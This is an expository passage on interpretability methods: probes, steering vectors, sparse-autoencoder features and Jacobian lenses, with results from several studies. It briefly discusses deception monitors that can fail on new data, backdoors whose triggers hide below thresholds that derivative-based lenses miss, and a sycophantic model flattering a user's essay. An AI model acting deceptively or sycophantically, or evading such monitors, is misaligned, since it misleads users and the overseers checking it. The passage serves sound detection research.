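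Probes can sometimes find information that a model uses. In an older example described by Belinkov, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's hidden states, which made the model better at matching verbs to their subjects. But a probe's accuracy alone can't establish that the model uses the information the probe finds.

### How information can be present and unused

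Some readable information is a by-product of other things the model has learned to do. To predict the next word of a contract, for example, a model has to represent the text as legal writing. A probe can then detect legal language in any later experiment, even one about a behaviour that does not depend on it. Ravichander and colleagues likewise recovered properties that were useless for the task.

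A direction may also carry information that the model has already used. Whatever an early layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe at layer 20 may be reading something that the model last used at layer 8. Elazar and colleagues suggest this explanation for their phrase-boundary results. When they hid the word to be predicted and removed the boundary information from earlier layers instead, the loss was largest around layers 5 to 7, although it was small for phrase starts.

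The direction may also reflect a confound. If a model's refusals tend to be more formal than its other answers, the mean-difference direction will detect refusals well on similar texts, but adding it may only make the answers more formal.

### Large features and small ones

Variance can also be a poor guide to importance, which is a problem for methods such as PCA. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Representation biases* with a small network trained to classify two independent features of its input. One was easy because it was linear in the input, and the other was hard because it was highly nonlinear. The network learned to classify both perfectly on new data, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%.

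The top principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. Comparisons between networks were misleading in the same way. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature.

Part of the reason is that networks learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance. Networks can also represent nonlinear features in several non-equivalent ways, which spreads the variance of those features over more dimensions.

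In this experiment, the hard feature was fully used but barely visible, the reverse of a feature that can be read but isn't used. The result also suggests why gradients and averages can disagree. Suppose both features change their own outputs by the same amount. The hard feature has a tenth of the other's variance, so its shift in the hidden state is about 1/√10 as long, and each unit of that shift must have about 3.2 times the effect. The hard feature would then be easier to steer with a small push.

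Labelled averages are less vulnerable to this bias than PCA or clustering, because the labels specify which feature to look for. The bias also affects sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which first reported these experiments, points out that training to minimise squared reconstruction error favours features with high variance.

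Causal tests don't fully solve the problem either. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test the features those methods miss. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contributions of others, making that feature look like the only cause. In principle, a computation can use only information that no simple probe could read. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so the necessary information stays encrypted in every intermediate state.

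### A readable variable that did not steer choices

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, represents the difference between open and settled outcomes, and whether this affects how much risk it takes. The test drew on the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they haven't sold, and less after one that has been settled.

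They computed a mean-difference direction at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair had an open outcome and the other a settled one. The direction worked well on new pairs. The settled prompt scored higher on it in 91.1% of 756 validation pairs, and in 80.6% of 324 pairs that asked the model to make a bet or an investment. On 40 pairs written by a different language model, the figures were 92.9% for the 28 general pairs and 75.0% for the 12 about risky choices.

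In the risk tasks, the model gave a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. Prompts that scored one standard deviation higher along the direction received wagers 84 francs larger. After Walsh and Barkett controlled for other differences between the prompts, such as their subject and the amounts of money involved, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs, the difference in score had a correlation of only 0.072 with the difference in wager and 0.001 with the difference in risk level.

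They then steered the model by adding the direction at the final token, at strengths of −50, 50, 75, 100 and 150. If the direction controlled risk-taking, the negative strength should have moved wagers the opposite way from the positive ones. But the average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs at every strength, including −50, and the median change was always zero.

This is what we would expect if the model represented the variable without using it to choose, but the intervention may also have been too weak. Walsh and Barkett argue that it wasn't, because a negative strength should at least have reversed the effect, but an intervention that is too weak would do nothing whether positive or negative. They also tried a task where the direction should clearly have mattered, asking the model to classify each outcome as realised (settled) or paper (open). A strength of +100 raised the share of "realised"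 answers from 14.0% to 19.8%, and −100 lowered it to 12.0%. These changes had the expected signs, but they were small, and a mistake had duplicated the instructions in some of the prompts. Without a task on which the same intervention clearly works, it is hard to tell whether the model doesn't use the variable or the intervention was too weak.

The direction may also have had no human-like effect to control. In a separate test that pooled answers from 25 models, larger settled losses led to larger wagers, the opposite of what happens in people.

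### Good detectors that steer unreliably

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found the same gap on a larger scale. Across 500 concepts, mean-difference directions were excellent detectors but scored far below prompting at steering. The steering score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, each from 0 to 2, for whether the response contains the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a low score can mean either that the direction had no effect or that it damaged the text.

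Their results for sparse autoencoders show more directly that choosing features that are better at detection doesn't necessarily improve steering. When they matched features to concepts by the features' existing labels, the features scored 0.695 at detection and 0.165 at steering. When they instead chose the feature that best detected each concept in their training examples, detection rose to 0.917, but steering fell slightly, to 0.157.

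Averages over many prompts can also hide how often steering has the opposite effect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs for each, and tested them on 500 new two-choice questions. The vectors worked on average, but on about a third of the questions, steering made the answer that showed the behaviour less likely relative to the alternative. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and we would expect 50% from a vector with no consistent effect.

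Braun found two signs that a vector would steer reliably. First, the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their average represents few of them well. Second, the two classes were well separated along the mean-difference direction. Behaviours that are easier to read along this direction therefore also tend to be easier to steer with it, although readability does not guarantee control.

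Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven prompt formats, and none was consistently better, although the cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one format were usually hard to steer with the rest, which suggests that the difficulty lies mainly in how the model represents the behaviour.

Braun also found that trained linear classifiers could separate the two classes with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weaker evidence than it seems that information can be readable without giving control over the output, because Braun measured the separation on the same examples used to train the classifiers. Each classifier had 1,000 training examples in a space of 4,096 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always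 separate the classes, even if the labels are random.

### Labels that describe a context

Steering can also have a clear effect that does not match the direction's label. Researchers usually label a sparse autoencoder's features by looking at the texts where each one is most active. They may then check the label by steering with the feature at one strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows that a feature can appear to do something different at other strengths.

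One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model said that it was an AI without personal thoughts or emotions. Adding the feature made these disclaimers less common, the opposite of the effect expected from its label. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. The rate fell to 34.4% at a strength of +500 and to zero at +1,000. The model instead began to write about contemplation and the nature of thought, but much of this text was repetitive. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 passed a test for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

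A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Subtracting it at a strength of 200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from its label, and left the text about as varied as it was without steering. But it also raised the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, which the label gave no reason to expect. The label correctly described the contexts in which the feature was active, but only part of what the feature did.

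It is unclear how common such cases are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen checked the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no other coherent switch of this kind, but the text usually degraded before the strength was large enough to change its style.

### What the objection leaves standing

Whether a direction affects the output matters little if the goal is only detection. In the two-number example, the number that had no effect on the output was by far the better detector. A monitor that alerts a person to deception needs a signal that reliably accompanies deception, which can be a by-product. But the by-product may stop accompanying the behaviour in new situations or after further training, so the monitor needs regular testing on new data. Belinkov likewise concludes that probes remain useful for measuring how easily information can be extracted. In the network that Lampinen and colleagues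 studied, the analysis was incomplete, but the easy feature that dominated the hidden states did affect the output.

A direction can also seem to have no effect because the steering test was flawed. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, revisited AxBench's poor results for sparse autoencoders. They matched features to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features then steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, but less well than prompting. One selection step favoured features with a strong effect on the output, but leaving it out made the results only modestly worse. Features chosen mainly because they detected a topic therefore usually steered the model towards it as well. However, topics like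 baseball may be easier to steer than behaviours like deception.

Steering may also fail because it is applied at the wrong layer or token. Walsh and Barkett steered at one layer and only at the final token, when the model may already have used the information at earlier tokens. A direction can also seem to have no effect because other directions can play the same role. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that Qwen could still write a recipe when they suppressed any one of three features at a moderate strength. When they suppressed all three at that strength, some recipes kept their format but had meaningless codes in place of ingredients. Testing the features only one at a time could have led a researcher to conclude that none of them mattered for recipes.

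Finally, the mean difference may be the wrong direction even when the layer is right. Wu and colleagues also used gradients through the model to train a single direction for each concept that both detected the concept and, when added, made suitable responses more likely. These directions detected concepts almost exactly as well as the mean difference did, but they scored 0.543 at steering, more than twice the mean difference's score.

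## How are causal directions computed from Jacobians?

Wu and colleagues trained a separate steering direction for each concept, which required example texts. Causal directions can also be calculated by differentiating the later layers with respect to a hidden state. This requires no labelled texts, but the researcher has to decide which change in the output to measure.

### Directions from a single input

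Let h be a model's hidden state at some layer and token position in a prompt. The simplest method is to pick one output score, such as the logit of the token "yes", and compute its gradient with respect to h. Let y be the final hidden state after normalisation, w the token's row in the unembedding, and J the Jacobian of y with respect to h. The logit is w·y, and its gradient is Jᵀw. Scaling this gradient to length 1 gives a causal direction.

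The gradient of a single logit can be misleading because softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, depends only on the differences between logits. A step that raises "yes" and "no" equally doesn't make "yes" more likely relative to "no". Differentiating the difference between the two logits avoids this problem. For a behaviour, the score can be the log-probability of a response that shows it minus that of a response that doesn't. For refusal, these could be a refusal and a helpful answer to the same request. Averaging the gradient of this score over many prompts gives a causal counterpart to the mean-difference direction.

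We can multiply a vector by a Jacobian in two ways without writing out the whole matrix. A forward product, Jδ, gives the change in every output that results from a change δ in the hidden state. A backward product, vᵀJ, is the gradient of a weighted combination of outputs with respect to the hidden state. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes backward products by working from the output towards the input. Either product takes a small multiple of the compute needed to run the model once, and one backward pass gives the gradient of a score with respect to the hidden state at every layer and token position.

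In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) use backward products to find which words in a prompt influence a prediction. They compute the gradient of a chosen score at each input token and use the gradient's length to measure that token's influence. When LLaMA-3.2 1B predicted a person's politics, the logit of "liberal" depended most on the word "Columbia", and the logit of "conservative" on "the South". They differentiated with respect to the input vectors, but the same calculation works at any later layer.

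Computing the full Jacobian takes much more computation. Each backward product gives one row and each forward product gives one column, so if the hidden states contain 4,096 numbers, the full matrix takes 4,096 products of either kind. A Jacobian that ended at the logits would have a row for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, so researchers usually compute the Jacobian only up to the final hidden state and multiply by the unembedding afterwards.

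With the full Jacobian J, a researcher can look for influential directions without choosing an output first. The singular value decomposition factors J as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are the right singular vectors. The first is the unit vector v that makes Jv longest, so a small step in that direction moves the final hidden state furthest. Each later one does the same among unit vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The singular values on the diagonal of Σ give the size of each effect.

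A researcher who needs only the strongest direction can find it without computing the whole matrix. They start with a random vector, multiply it by J and then by Jᵀ, and rescale the result to length 1. They repeat the multiplications and rescaling until the vector stops changing. Each round requires one forward and one backward product.

PCA ranks directions by how much the hidden states vary along them, while singular vectors rank them by how much a step along them changes what the network computes later. In the two-number network described earlier, which has a single output, the first right singular vector is the gradient direction.

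### From one prompt to a Jacobian lens

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the way it uses the concept in that prompt. To separate them, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic averaged Jacobians over many texts. They introduced the result, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For layer ℓ, the matrix is

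J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

where t is the position of the hidden state and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from data similar to what models see in pretraining.

To compute one row of the matrix, Gurnee and colleagues add up one coordinate of the final hidden state over all positions in a text and backpropagate from the total. This gives a gradient at every earlier layer and position, which they average over positions and texts. They repeat this for each coordinate, and the same backward passes provide the matrices for all layers. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of positions, and the two positions are the same in only 128 of them, so almost all the pairs concern effects on later tokens.

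To read a hidden state h, the researcher multiplies it by the matrix and treats the result as a final hidden state:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here W_U is the unembedding, and norm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number called its gain. The output ranks every token in the vocabulary. J describes the effects of small changes, but this formula applies it to the whole hidden state, as if the later layers were linear.

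Each row of W_U J is the J-lens vector for one token, which is the token's unembedding row multiplied by Jᵀ. Apart from the final normalisation, this vector is the average gradient of the token's logit over many contexts, so it generalises the single-prompt gradient. Its dot product with h approximates the token's score. Adding it to h makes the model more likely, on average, to output that token now or later.

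The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix, so that the later layers leave the hidden state unchanged. This assumption can change which token ranks first. For example, suppose the hidden state is (1, 8), the unembedding is the identity, and J is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.1. The logit lens gives the first token a score of 1 and the second a score of 8, so it ranks the second token first. The J-lens multiplies the hidden state by J to get (2, 0.8), so it ranks the first token first. Normalisation doesn't affect either ranking if all its gains are 1.

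As in the two-number network, the larger coordinate has less influence on the output, because later layers pass on only a tenth of it.

### The J-space

A typical vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions. The same hidden state can therefore be written as a combination of J-lens vectors in countless ways, and we learn nothing about it from the fact that such a combination exists. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a few of the vectors were strongly active at a time. They define the J-space as the set of sums of at most k J-lens vectors with non-negative coefficients, and usually set k no higher than 25. The J-space is not an ordinary subspace, because adding two of its points can give a point that requires more than k vectors.

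Gradient pursuit finds the part of a hidden state that lies in the J-space. The algorithm adds J-lens vectors one at a time, each time choosing the one that best matches the part of the hidden state not yet explained by the vectors already chosen, and adjusts the coefficients as it goes. The result is less repetitive than a list of the highest-scoring tokens. Suppose the vectors for "big" and "large" are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the hidden state is (2, 0). The scores are 2 and 1.6, so both words rank highly. But the hidden state is twice the vector for "big", so the decomposition contains only "big".

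The J-space part accounted for at most 10% of the variance of the hidden states at any layer. PCA could therefore easily miss it.

### Why use a derivative instead of a regression?

The tuned lens, an older method, also corrects the logit lens with a matrix for each layer, but it finds the matrix by a kind of regression. Training adjusts the matrix and a constant vector to make that layer's readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. On prompts that require an intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to show the answer instead of that step.

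Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper, and their responses appeared together in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They include a review by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda argues that a regression finds what usually follows a hidden state, including conclusions that later layers have yet to compute, while a derivative measures the effect of an addition too small to trigger those computations.

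Suppose a number x in the hidden state is 1 when the model has identified the planet Mars and 0 otherwise. The logit of "Mars" is 0.3x. Later layers raise the logit of "red" by 1, but only if x is above 0.5. A regression over many texts gives a slope of 0.3 for "Mars" and 1 for "red", so it ranks "red" first whenever the model has identified Mars. The derivative for "red" is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, because a tiny change in x doesn't move it past 0.5. The derivative for "Mars" is 0.3, so the J-lens ranks "Mars" first.

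The two methods agree when the hidden states have a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) and the later layers are smooth. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) use Stein's identity in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* to show that the average Jacobian then exactly equals the best regression slope. In the example, x takes only two values, so no text falls near the threshold where the output for "red" changes. If x had a Gaussian distribution, some texts would fall near it, and their large derivatives would raise the average to the regression slope.

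Yan and colleagues judge the J-lens by how well it approximates the best linear prediction of later hidden states, so they treat any gap between the two as an error. They found that this error was larger in earlier layers of Qwen3-8B. Nanda argues that the gap can be useful, because the best prediction of a later state also contains the answer, which the researcher wants to keep separate from the steps leading to it.

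By Stein's identity, an average can also approximate a causal direction. To handle words longer than one token, Gurnee and colleagues collected passages that naturally led up to each of about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the hidden states at the ends of its passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and multiplied the difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which corrects for the way the coordinates vary together. If the hidden states were Gaussian, the result would approximately equal the J-lens vector.

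For single-token concepts, these directions performed about as well as J-lens vectors on multi-step questions, but like the tuned lens, they sometimes showed the answer too early. This supports Nanda's explanation, since these directions are also close to a regression. The comparison with the tuned lens is weaker evidence because the tuned lens is also trained to predict only the next token, whereas the J-lens counts effects on later tokens as well.

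### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the model to compute a known intermediate concept, which was a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted the concept as recovered if it was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer. They combined the recovery rates for different values of k into a score that equals 1 if the concept always ranks first.

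The J-lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for questions requiring several facts and for word associations, but much larger for multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poems and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing for associations and poems, where the next token at the tested position was a full stop or a new line.

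On one question, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". As depth increased, the top J-lens token changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but gave meaningless fragments before 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards.

The tuned lens scores low partly because of the choice of test. The test counts only intermediate concepts as successes, so a lens that shows the answer early is bound to do badly. The ranking reversed when the lenses were tested on next-token prediction. The tuned lens was best at every depth, while the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network.

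Tests that change the hidden states avoid this problem, because they measure whether the directions affect the output. On the questions requiring several facts, ablating the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as ablating the corresponding vector from either of the other lenses. The measure was KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the old and new probabilities, which is zero if the probabilities have not changed.

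The team also swapped concepts by measuring how much of each of two tokens' vectors the hidden state contained and exchanging the two amounts. Everything perpendicular to both vectors stayed the same. For example, a model whose hidden state represented soccer named rugby after a swap. In all three sizes of Claude the team tested, swaps along J-lens vectors changed the answer to match the new concept substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors.

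The J-lens's advantage depends on depth. In the first third of the model, none of the lenses gave meaningful readouts, and the J-lens vectors were nearly perpendicular to the logit lens vectors. Between about 38% and 58% of the way through the model, the average cosine between the J-lens and logit lens vectors rose from near 0 to about 0.7, and the J-lens often revealed concepts that the logit lens did not. The two lenses' readouts converged in later layers, and in the last few layers all three lenses showed the predicted next token.

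The logit lens can also fail entirely on some language models, as Belrose and colleagues found with BLOOM and OPT (cited in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026). In Claude, however, Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens, which needs no fitting, captured much of the same content as the J-lens in later layers.

### How much of the gain comes from later tokens?

Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens corrects for changes between layers and counts effects on later tokens. Nanda points out that, in the paper's tests, a J-lens restricted to effects at the same position does only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the measured gain therefore comes from including later tokens.

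Factual recall suggests why later tokens matter. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves facts about Jordan, including basketball, when it processes his name. "Basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Jordan", so a lens based only on the next token may rank it low. But the hidden state at "Jordan" makes "basketball" more likely a few tokens later, and the J-lens includes that effect.

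The test may understate the benefit of correcting for changes between layers. It counts a lens as successful if the lens finds the concept at any layer, and many intermediate concepts are still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well. Gurnee and colleagues reported that even the same-position version gave better readouts than the logit lens in somewhat earlier layers.

Yan and colleagues varied which pairs of positions to include when they computed the lens for Qwen3-8B. They counted how many combinations of layer and position had the intermediate concept among the top 10 tokens. They also counted how many consecutive layers, counting back from the last one, ranked the text's actual next token first. The table shows averages over six tasks.

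| Position pairs included | Combinations showing the intermediate concept | Final layers showing the next token |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 1.00 |
| Different positions only | 15.02 | 0.63 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.45 | 0.98 |

On this measure, leaving out later tokens did little harm. The study measured how widely a concept appeared, not whether the lens found it at all, and its table doesn't include the logit lens for comparison, so the result doesn't contradict Nanda's finding. But it suggests that the importance of later tokens varies with the model and the test.

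The study also found that a small fraction of position pairs accounted for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or its neighbours, while others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones. Keeping only the strongest 10% or 20% of pairs made intermediate concepts appear more widely, so averaging over every pair probably adds noise.

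### Cost and replication

Fitting the J-lens takes one backward pass per text for each dimension of the hidden state, so fitting on 1,000 texts takes about 4.1 million passes for a model with 4,096 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens outperformed the other two lenses with 10 texts, and that more data improved it only modestly. Fitting on 10 texts would take about 41,000 passes for the same model. Applying a fitted lens takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer before the unembedding.

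Nanda also fitted a lens to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger open model. Fitting it on four texts took about an hour on eight H200 graphics processors. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, though the checks were limited. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, provides fitted lenses for 36 models, the largest being a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to reproduce the paper's main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted to 25 texts. They left out the first four tokens of each text, whose hidden states were unusually large. They reproduced the results for multilingual prompts and misspelled words. Scores for word associations were low, but they counted these as a success too, because their test accepted only one correct word and related words ranked much higher. Swapping the item the model was about to name had a weak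 effect in the expected direction.

The tests on poems and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or the replication had mistakes. On questions requiring several facts, swapping the intermediate concept's vector changed the answer, but swapping the answer's own vector always worked better.

Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related that changing one directly changes the other, without the model working out the capital from the country. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept was the more effective intervention, as we would expect if the model computed the answer from it. The evidence that J-lens vectors can identify separate steps of factual reasoning is therefore much stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

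### What counts as a large effect?

The right singular vectors of J are the directions that move the final hidden state furthest. But a large movement in that state can have little effect on the model's output. The final normalisation may shrink the coordinate that moved, or the movement may affect only tokens that are already extremely unlikely.

A better measure for many purposes is the change in the model's output probabilities. Let p be the vector of next-token probabilities, and let J now be the Jacobian from the hidden state to the logits. The derivative of token i's probability with respect to token j's logit is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if i and j are the same token and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise. Together, these derivatives form the softmax Jacobian

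F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. As *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) shows, a small change δ in the hidden state produces a KL divergence between the old and new predictions of approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀFJ

There is no first-order term because KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed. Liu and colleagues point out that the network's curvature does not contribute for the same reason, so G can be calculated using only first derivatives of the network. The directions that affect the prediction most are the eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues.

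δᵀGδ is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its current probability. Raising every logit by the same amount produces zero variance and therefore has no effect. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) gives an equivalent form in which J ends at the final hidden state and the middle matrix is the covariance of the unembedding's rows, weighted by the same probabilities.

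Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. One direction raises the third token's logit by 1, and another raises the first token's logit by 0.2. The first direction has five times the effect if we measure the length of the change in logits. But the second has about ten times the effect if we measure KL divergence, which is about ½ × 0.2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 for the second direction and about ½ × 1² × 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.0005 for the first.

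The choice of measure has created spurious directions in Google's Gemma-4-31B. The gains in the model's final normalisation shrink some directions about 30 times as much as others. One analysis ranked directions by how far they moved the final hidden state before these gains were applied. A few directions seemed to account for nearly all the variance, but steering along them had little effect, and they no longer dominated once the calculation included the gains.

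The J-lens readout applies the final normalisation, which includes the gains, so this error affects only calculations that use the Jacobian without them. *J-Comm* (2026), which uses J-lens vectors for communication between models, multiplies each token's unembedding row by the gains before multiplying by Jᵀ.

Including the gains only partly solved the problem in Gemma. In early layers, the directions that changed the logits most made tiny increases across a huge number of tokens, many of which never appeared in the analysed texts. Measuring size in logits treats every token as equally important, however improbable. The analysis therefore used the average square root of the KL divergence instead, which limited the influence of a few extreme cases. At layer 30, the strongest direction then separated British spellings and personal narration from corporate language, and steering along it changed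 the model's writing accordingly. This exploratory analysis examined only a few directions closely.

The choice of measure also affects steering. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the step that changes a concept by a set amount while changing the overall prediction as little as possible. If q is the gradient of the concept's score, the best step points along G⁻¹q, with G adjusted slightly so that it can be inverted. This direction generally differs from the gradient unless G weights all directions equally. For example, if two coordinates raise the score equally but G weights changes in the first 100 times as heavily, the best step moves 100 times as far along the second.

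They tested this on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs", and compared it with a version that ignored G. For the same change in verb form, the version that ignored G shifted the probabilities of unrelated tokens more, by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. The figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers only. Computing the full Jacobian for these models would have taken thousands of products at every step, so they used an approximation that required a few hundred partial runs of the model per case.

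Verb forms suit this method because a list of word pairs defines both the intended change and the tokens that should stay the same. Unwanted changes in the output are much harder to specify for a behaviour such as flattery, which can affect almost any word in a response.

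## When do Jacobian directions miss a behaviour or give it the wrong name?

The J-lens measures the effects of very small changes, averages them over many texts and expresses the result in single tokens. Each of these steps can hide a behaviour that the network has.

### Behaviours behind a threshold

Suppose the strength of a behaviour, y, depends on one coordinate h of the hidden state:

y = σ(10(h − 1)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

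The sigmoid function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so y stays near 0 until h approaches 1 and then climbs quickly. On ordinary inputs, h is 0 and the derivative of y is 10 × σ(−10) × (1 − σ(−10)), or about 0.00045. Multiplying this by a step of 2 gives a predicted change in y of about 0.0009, but the true change is 0.9999.

Ranking directions by their derivatives would put this one near the bottom, even though a step along it turns the behaviour fully on. Averaging over more texts helps only if h comes close to 1 in enough of them. The derivative peaks at 2.5 when h is 1, so if h were 1 in one text out of a thousand and 0 in the rest, the average derivative would be only about 0.003. Backdoors are especially likely to cause this problem, because texts without the trigger may never bring h near the threshold. The same property was useful in the Mars example, because it kept "red" from crowding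 out the intermediate step.

Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude's hidden state can switch abruptly when the input changes gradually. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries, gradually changing the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state moved steadily from one country to the other. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. A derivative taken away from the jump would be small, even though a large enough change in the mixture switches the country.

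One fix is to average the derivative along the whole path of a large step. Between h = 0 and h = 2, the average slope of y is about 0.5, and multiplying it by the step of 2 gives the full change in y. But the researcher has to know where the path should end. If they know the trigger, they can use the hidden state it produces. Otherwise, they still have to search for the direction.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) makes a smaller repair by changing how derivatives pass through each MLP. Many transformers use the function SiLU(z) = z × σ(z) there. Its ordinary derivative is the slope of the curve at z, but the R-lens uses σ(z), the slope of a straight line from the origin to the curve. At z ≈ −1.28 the curve reaches its minimum, so its slope is zero, while the slope of the line is 0.22. The R-lens therefore passes some influence through a unit that the ordinary derivative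 treats as having no effect. But it passes almost none through a unit that is almost completely off, since σ(z) is only about 0.00005 at z = −10.

### Effects that cancel out

Averaging can also hide a direction that has large effects even for small steps. If a step of 1 raises an output by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, the average effect is 0, but the average squared effect is 9. For example, a sycophantic model might have a direction that represents the user's high opinion of an essay. Moving along it could make "yes" more likely when the user asks whether the essay is good and less likely when the user asks whether it is bad.

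*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that the averaged J-lens vector is, to a first approximation, the steepest steering direction across contexts. If a direction's effects cancel across contexts, an average of zero is the right answer for a researcher who has to add the same vector in every context, because adding that direction would achieve nothing on average. But a researcher who wanted to know whether the network uses the direction would wrongly conclude from the zero that it does not.

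Averaging JᵀJ instead of J avoids the cancellation. The leading eigenvectors of this average are the directions with the largest average squared effect, so the direction in the example scores 9, while one with a constant effect of 1 scores 1. However, squaring removes the sign, so the result can show that a direction matters but not which words it makes more likely.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. Let K be the Jacobian from a hidden state in one context to the final hidden state a certain number of tokens later (the lag). For a direction v, Kv is the effect of a small step per unit of distance. Let g be the average of Kv over all lags in one context. They define

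magnitude = E‖Kv‖

lag coherence = E‖g‖ / E‖Kv‖

context coherence = ‖E[g]‖ / E‖g‖

where E is an average over contexts and, for Kv, over lags as well. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. Lag coherence is 1 if a step pushes the final hidden state in the same direction at every lag, and context coherence is 1 if it does so in every context.

The product of magnitude, lag coherence and context coherence is ‖E[g]‖, the length of Jv, so the first right singular vector of J is the direction with the largest product. If the cancelling direction has the same effect at every lag, its magnitude is 3, its lag coherence is 1 and its context coherence is 0. Its product is therefore 0, and it ranks below a direction with a constant effect of 1.

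This also limits what J-lens vectors can contain. Each one is a weighted sum of the singular directions, and the weight of each direction is proportional to its singular value. A direction with a singular value of zero is missing from every token's vector, so no choice of token will reveal it.

None of the three quantities depends on how much the hidden states vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the selected directions can explain anywhere from almost none to almost all of the variance. The theory is therefore compatible with the J-space's small share of the variance in Claude but doesn't predict it.

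They tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained to predict tokens generated by three hidden variables, each moving around its own ring of states. Changing a variable's speed changed its lag coherence. With speeds of 0, 2 and 4 steps on a ring of eight states, the J-lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in every training run for the first layer and in all but one for the second.

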